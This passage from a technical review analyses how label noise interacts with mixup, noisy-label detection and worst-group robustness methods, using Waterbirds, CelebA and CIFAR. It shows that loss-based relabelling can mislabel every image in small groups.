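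With 10% of the labels flipped, about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep their label. About 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land also receive the label "waterbird". The group labelled "waterbird on land" therefore has about 400 members, and 87% of them are landbirds:

| Labelled group | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,148 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 951 | 18 | 1.9% |
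| Landbird on water | 166 | 106 | 39% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 350 | 87% |

Far less noise is enough to cause trouble. If a small group has a members and the large group on the same background has b, wrong labels outnumber correct ones in the small labelled group once the noise rate exceeds

a/(a + b)

For waterbirds on land, the limit is 56/3,554, or 1.6%. For blond men in CelebA, it is 2.0%.

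At 10% noise, the same-class rule will usually pair a waterbird on water with a landbird on land and label the mixture entirely "waterbird". The same-background rule will usually pair two landbirds on land and label them as a mixture of both classes. Since both rules draw heavily on the small labelled groups, they also raise the share of wrong labels in training:

| Way of drawing examples | Share of wrong labels |
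|---|---|
| At random, as in ERM and plain mixup | 10% |
| Same class, other background | 27% |
| Same background, other class | 38% |
| All four labelled groups equally often | 32% |

Ordinary resampling has the same problem. When it draws the four labelled groups equally often, 47% of the sampled landbirds on land are labelled "waterbird", so the correct label has only a narrow majority. Mixing cannot correct this, because averaging labels leaves their bias unchanged.

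Methods that look for difficult examples have a similar weakness. Both *UMIX* and its successor assume that the labels contain no noise, because noisy examples are hard to distinguish from those in small groups. Suppose the first network uses only the background. At 10% noise on Waterbirds, its predictions would differ from the labels of 216 correctly labelled birds from the small groups and about 456 mislabelled birds from the large ones. About two-thirds of the examples that receive extra weight would therefore have wrong labels. The same share of the difficult examples that Just Mix Once puts into its mixtures would be mislabelled.

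Yao and colleagues tested LISA on one dataset with noisy labels, a version of ColoredMNIST in which a quarter of the labels are wrong. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with reweighting, 71.8% with reweighting and plain mixup, and 73.3% with LISA. Plain mixup, which pairs examples at random, therefore gave most of this improvement over reweighting. If the test labels have the same errors, a classifier that ignores colour cannot do much better than 75%, so LISA came close to the limit.

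But this test probably avoids the problem with small groups. If Yao and colleagues assigned colours according to the noisy labels, as in the original ColoredMNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong in every labelled group, whatever its size. In Waterbirds, however, the pictures already have their backgrounds when the labels are changed, so the wrong labels are concentrated in the small groups. The studies discussed above report no other test of selective mixing with deliberately corrupted labels.

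## What happens to small groups when mixup is combined with the detection of wrong labels?

Most systems that use mixup against label noise today first estimate which labels are wrong. They have much higher average accuracy than plain mixup, but they are likely to discard correct labels in small groups. They treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, and a correctly labelled waterbird on land can have as high a loss as a mislabelled landbird. Their main results are averages, so it is uncertain how much this harms small groups. Methods designed for both label noise and small groups have kept worst-group accuracy high in tests, but they rely on some correctly labelled data and don't use mixup.

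### Fitting two distributions to the losses

Networks usually learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so wrong labels tend to have a higher loss early in training. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, used this to estimate the probability that each label is wrong. After every epoch, they calculate the loss on each training example and fit two overlapping beta distributions, one to the low losses and one to the high ones. If π is the share of examples in the high-loss distribution, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an example with loss ℓ belongs to it:

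w = π · p_high(ℓ) / [π · p_high(ℓ) + (1 − π) · p_low(ℓ)]

The method treats w as the probability of a wrong label and replaces the label y with

(1 − w)y + wz

where z is the one-hot vector for the class that the network currently predicts. Suppose that 40% of examples belong to the high-loss distribution, and that at the loss of the ship labelled "frog" this distribution has a density of 0.6 and the other a density of 0.1. Then w is 0.8. If the network predicts "ship", the new label is 80% "ship" and 20% "frog".

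Arazo and colleagues then mix the examples at α = 32, using the corrected labels. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Method | 20% random labels | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.9% | 58.4% | 26.3% |
| Label correction alone | 83.4% | 65.0% | 64.2% |
| Mixup alone | 92.3% | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| Both | 93.8% | 91.9% | 86.6% |

At 20% noise, mixup provides most of the gain, and correction adds only 1.5 points. At 80%, correction alone beats mixup alone, and the two together do far better than either. With 80% random labels, about 72% of labels are wrong, so both labels are wrong in about half of mixed pairs. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the correction-only runs used a different training schedule and the combined method has an extra penalty that stops the network from assigning every image to one class.

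Correcting labels lowers accuracy when the labels are already clean. The combined method finished at 93.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for mixup alone, and at 66.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.4%. A likely reason is that the method always fits a high-loss distribution, which contains difficult but correctly labelled examples when no labels are wrong.

Arazo and colleagues also used the estimates to guide the mixing, making each picture's share of a mixture proportional to its probability of having a correct label. A picture with a probability of 90% makes up nine-tenths of a mixture with one at 10%. On CIFAR-10 with 90% random labels, final accuracy was 9.9% with ordinary mixing, no better than guessing, and 50.0% with guided mixing. With 80% random labels, however, guided mixing lowered final accuracy from 86.6% to 80.5%.

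### How DivideMix works

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, discard suspect labels and use the examples as unlabelled data. They train two networks as follows:

1. Train both networks on all the examples for a few epochs, with the labels as they are.
2. At the start of each later epoch, fit two Gaussian distributions to each network's losses. These give every example a probability c of being correctly labelled. Examples with c of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest lose them. Each network trains on the division that comes from the other network's losses.
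3. For each labelled example, average the network's predictions for two randomly altered copies of the image. Call the result p, and replace the label y with cy + (1 − c)p.
4. For each unlabelled example, use the average prediction of both networks as the label.
5. Sharpen the new labels by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. For example, 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%.
6. Mix each example with a random partner from either set, so that the example itself makes up at least half of the mixture, and update the network.

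The second network is there because memorising a wrong label lowers its loss, so a single network would keep treating that label as correct. Li, Socher and Hoi also penalise confident predictions in the first step when the noise is asymmetric. Without this penalty, the network quickly fits the wrong labels, and nearly all the losses fall close to zero.

Li, Socher and Hoi weight the loss on the unlabelled examples separately, and they set this weight to zero for Clothing1M and for CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric or 40% asymmetric noise. In those cases a suspect example affects the main loss only as the smaller part of a mixture with a trusted one. Another term pushes the average prediction towards equal shares for all classes. This suits CIFAR-10, whose classes are equally large, but not Waterbirds, whose classes differ in size.

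DivideMix finished far ahead of plain mixup, especially at high noise rates:

| Dataset | Method | 20% random labels | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 92.3% | 77.6% | 46.7% | 43.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | DivideMix | 95.7% | 94.4% | 92.9% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup | 66.0% | 46.6% | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | DivideMix | 76.9% | 74.2% | 59.6% | 31.0% |

Li, Socher and Hoi also removed parts of the system one at a time. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, removing the label refinement in step 3 lowered final accuracy from 92.1% to 86.3%. None of their variants removes the mixing, so the comparison by Arazo and colleagues is better evidence of what mixing contributes to such a system.

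### Choosing partners and using neighbours

In *SelectMix*, Liu, Li and colleagues split the training data into several parts and predict each part's labels with a network trained on the others. If the prediction disagrees with an example's label, they mix the example with one that the network reliably assigns to the predicted class. The mixed label gives weight λ to the original label and 1 − λ to the predicted one. They leave the other examples unmixed.

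On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, SelectMix finished at 91.0% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for plain mixup. With 40% asymmetric noise, the figures were 91.1% and 81.9%. A second mixup baseline in the same table, marked with an asterisk, came within 1.3 points of SelectMix at symmetric noise rates up to 60%, so the choice of mixing partners may explain only a small part of SelectMix's lead over plain mixup. At 80% noise, SelectMix's best epoch reached only 44.4%, compared with 56.9% for plain mixup, probably because the predictions it uses to choose partners were mostly wrong.

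Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *XMix*, keep the basic procedure of DivideMix but add information from the images themselves. They take a DINOv2 network, which learned from images without labels, adapt it to the dataset, and find each image's nearest neighbours in its features. The neighbours serve three purposes:

- The agreement between neighbours' labels gives a rough estimate of the noise rate, which determines the system's settings.
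- If a trusted image has neighbours with the same label, those neighbours become trusted too. The search is twice as wide for the class with the fewest trusted images.
- An untrusted image gets its new label from the predictions for its neighbours, and trusted neighbours count double.

With 90% random labels on CIFAR-10, these changes raised the accuracy of DivideMix from 76.0% to 91.2%. At 98%, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 41.4%, but at 20% noise it rose by only 0.3 points. When Li, Lu and colleagues added the same changes to ProMix, a more recent system, accuracy at 90% noise rose from 93.4% to 95.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.9% to 68.0% on CIFAR-100. Some of the larger gains may come from DINOv2's pretraining, which the original DivideMix did not have.

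### What does a high loss mean?

Many worst-group methods, such as Group DRO and Just Train Twice, give more weight to examples or groups with a high loss, on the assumption that the model has not learned them well enough. DivideMix instead treats a high loss as a sign that the label is wrong, so it would discard the labels of many examples that these methods emphasise.

Suppose DivideMix is trained on Waterbirds with 10% symmetric noise, and after the first few epochs both of its networks rely entirely on the background and give the matching class a probability of 90%. A label that matches the background would then have a loss of 0.11, and one that doesn't would have a loss of 2.30. The fitted distributions would separate these two values, so DivideMix would discard every label that conflicts with the background.

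These 672 labels, 456 wrong and 216 correct, belong to the same examples that would get extra weight from UMIX. The networks then guess new labels from the background, and sharpening raises their confidence from 90% to 99%. We can compare the number of images with a wrong label, or with a guess that favours the wrong class, before and after this step:

| Group | Images | Wrong before | Wrong after |
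|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 350 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 106 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 18 | 184 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 6 | 56 |
| All | 4,795 | 480 | 240 |

Relabelling reduces the overall share of wrong labels from 10% to 5%, but it leaves every image in the two small groups with a wrong label. The 24 images in these groups that were already mislabelled keep their wrong labels, and all the others are changed from correct to wrong. Applying mixup afterwards can't repair this, whereas plain mixup would have left about 90% of the labels in each group correct.

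The detection looks excellent when measured over the whole training set, where it catches 95% of the wrong labels and keeps 95% of the correct ones. Li, Socher and Hoi similarly evaluate their detector by how well it separates correct from wrong labels over all of CIFAR-10. The problem doesn't show in the fitted probabilities either. They put nearly all 672 images in the high-loss distribution with near certainty, although 32% of those images have correct labels. Using two networks doesn't help if both learn the background first.

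Real networks are less extreme than this. By the end of training, ERM on Waterbirds classifies more than half of the worst group correctly, so a system that used those predictions would discard fewer correct labels. But DivideMix first divides the data after a short period of training, and Just Mix Once relies on most mistakes at that stage coming from small groups.

DivideMix can select images unevenly even when the data is not divided into groups. Li, Lu and colleagues found that with 90% label noise on CIFAR-10, it selected very different numbers of images from different classes, although the classes are equally large. They attribute this to some classes being easier to learn. Their wider search for neglected classes addresses this problem, but it does not balance the groups within a class.

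Whether neighbours help a small group depends on what the features mainly reflect. If they reflect the type of bird, trusted waterbirds on water could bring waterbirds on land into the trusted set. If they reflect the background, a waterbird on land will get its new label from landbirds. Jo and colleagues warn that pictures of different birds can have similar features because they share a background.

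SelectMix should do less harm in this example because it keeps part of the original label. It would mix a waterbird on land that the network misclassifies as a landbird with a real landbird, and label the mixture as part waterbird and part landbird. That label is correct, and if the real landbird is also on land, LISA might have chosen the same pair. However, a mislabelled landbird also keeps part of its wrong label. Liu, Li and colleagues state that SelectMix never does harm on clean data, but they assume that the network's predictions then match all the labels. On clean Waterbirds, the predictions would often differ from the labels in the small groups.

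### Wrong labels and methods that learn from mistakes

The opposite interpretation of a high loss can fail even worse. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that retrain only a network's last layer. SELF retrains it on the misclassified examples with the highest losses. RAD trains a heavily regularised classifier, which should rely on the spurious feature, and then gives extra weight to the examples that classifier gets wrong.

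Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed RAD for data with errors in the domain labels, such as the recorded backgrounds in Waterbirds. RAD doesn't use domain labels during training, so these errors can't affect it at that stage. However, errors in the class labels can change which examples count as mistakes. A first classifier that resists memorisation doesn't solve this, because its correct predictions differ from the wrong labels, and all the mislabelled examples end up among the apparent mistakes. Mixup could therefore make the problem worse if it reduced memorisation in the first stage.

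Stromberg and colleagues' remedy is to correct the labels first. They find the k nearest neighbours of each example in the network's features and replace its label with the majority label among them. If 21 neighbours all truly belong to the same class and each has a 30% chance of being mislabelled, the majority is wrong only 2.6% of the time. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under symmetric noise:

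| Method | Clean | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| SELF with label spreading | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| RAD with label spreading | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

With two classes, an accuracy of 0.7% is far worse than guessing. SELF keeps the examples with the highest losses, and under label noise nearly all of these are mislabelled, so the new last layer learns to give the opposite answer.

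Label spreading had favourable conditions in this test. The network that supplied the features was trained on clean labels. The noisy data for retraining came from the validation set, where each class appears about equally often on land and on water. Stromberg and colleagues chose the settings using separate clean data with known groups. When Jo and colleagues added noise to the whole training process, RAD with label spreading fell to 82.4% at 10% noise and 68.9% at 30%.

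### Using clean examples to judge the noisy ones

GSR, the method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, judges an example by its effect on other examples instead of by its loss. It trains a network on about 90% of the training data, then retrains the last layer on the rest while adjusting the weight of each example. A separate target set with correct labels and known groups guides the adjustment. The influence of example i on the target loss is

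−∇L_targetᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where ∇L_target and ∇ℓᵢ are the gradients of the target loss and of the loss on example i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. The formula estimates how much the target loss would change if the example had slightly more weight. A correctly labelled waterbird on land should lower the loss on the worst target group, so its weight rises. A landbird labelled "waterbird" should raise the target loss, so its weight falls, even if both training examples have the same high loss.

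With clean labels, GSR reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA. Leaving out H lowered the Waterbirds figure to 87.5%. In the test with wrong labels, almost all mislabelled examples from the small groups received weights close to zero. That test changed only the labels used for retraining, so it does not show what happens when the network also learns its features from noisy labels.

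POTER, Jo and colleagues' method, does face noise in the whole training set. It measures the resemblance between training and validation pictures by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one collection of examples into another. The cost of matching two pictures with the same label is the squared distance between their features. For each training picture, the calculation gives a number fᵢ that measures how much the total cost would rise if the picture had more weight. POTER then sets

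wᵢ ∝ exp(−fᵢ/τ)

where τ controls how uneven the weights are. If fᵢ is higher by 2τ, the picture gets about one-seventh of the weight.

Besides measuring closeness, optimal transport lowers the weights of common kinds of training picture, because many similar pictures have to share a limited number of validation pictures. When Jo and colleagues replaced it with plain distances to the nearest validation pictures, worst-group accuracy on clean Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 76.7%.

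#### Noise confined to small groups

Symmetric noise leaves most labels in each group correct. Jo and colleagues also tested group-concentrated noise, which they added only to the two small groups in Waterbirds and to blond men in CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy by the noise rate within those groups:

| Dataset | Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
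| Waterbirds | RAD with label spreading | 88.1% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 52.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.0% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 78.3% |
| CelebA | RAD with label spreading | 79.4% | 76.9% | 73.3% | 70.4% | 73.0% | 63.7% |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.6% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 84.8% |

At the highest rate, only about 144 labels in Waterbirds (3%) are wrong, and only 0.5% of those in CelebA. On Waterbirds, these 144 errors harmed RAD with label spreading far more than about 1,440 errors spread evenly over the data, which left it at 68.9%. This harm would be hard to predict from an estimate of the overall noise rate.

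Majority voting makes label noise worse once most labels in a neighbourhood are wrong. With 21 neighbours and a noise rate of 60%, the majority is wrong 83% of the time. Accuracy on Waterbirds fell well before the noise rate reached 50%, perhaps because the neighbours of a waterbird on land also include landbirds on land.

POTER can still identify the correct labels because its validation set is clean. For Waterbirds, that set contains 599 pictures from the two small groups, while the training set has 240. Somebody with that many correct labels could also retrain the last layer on them directly, which is called deep feature reweighting. This reached 92.9% on clean Waterbirds in the GSR paper's comparison, but Jo and colleagues did not include this version in their noise experiments.

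The validation set can be smaller or less clean, at least when the training labels are correct. With about 60 validation pictures for comparison, POTER still reached 89.8% on Waterbirds. When 30% of the validation labels used for the weights were wrong, it reached 82.5%. Without group labels in the validation set, it reached 89.3%, although the groups in that set are already fairly well balanced.

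POTER had no clear advantage on CivilComments. At 30% symmetric noise, its worst-group accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 62.9% for RAD with label spreading and 63.3% for AFR, which gives more weight to high-loss examples. Jo and colleagues suggest the main difficulty on this dataset is the shortage of toxic comments, which balancing the classes already addresses.

None of these noise experiments includes a mixing method. Jo and colleagues compare POTER with LISA only on the standard datasets. POTER scored 1.7 points higher on Waterbirds and 1.1 points higher on CelebA, while LISA scored 1.6 points higher on CivilComments. Unlike POTER, LISA used group labels for the training data.
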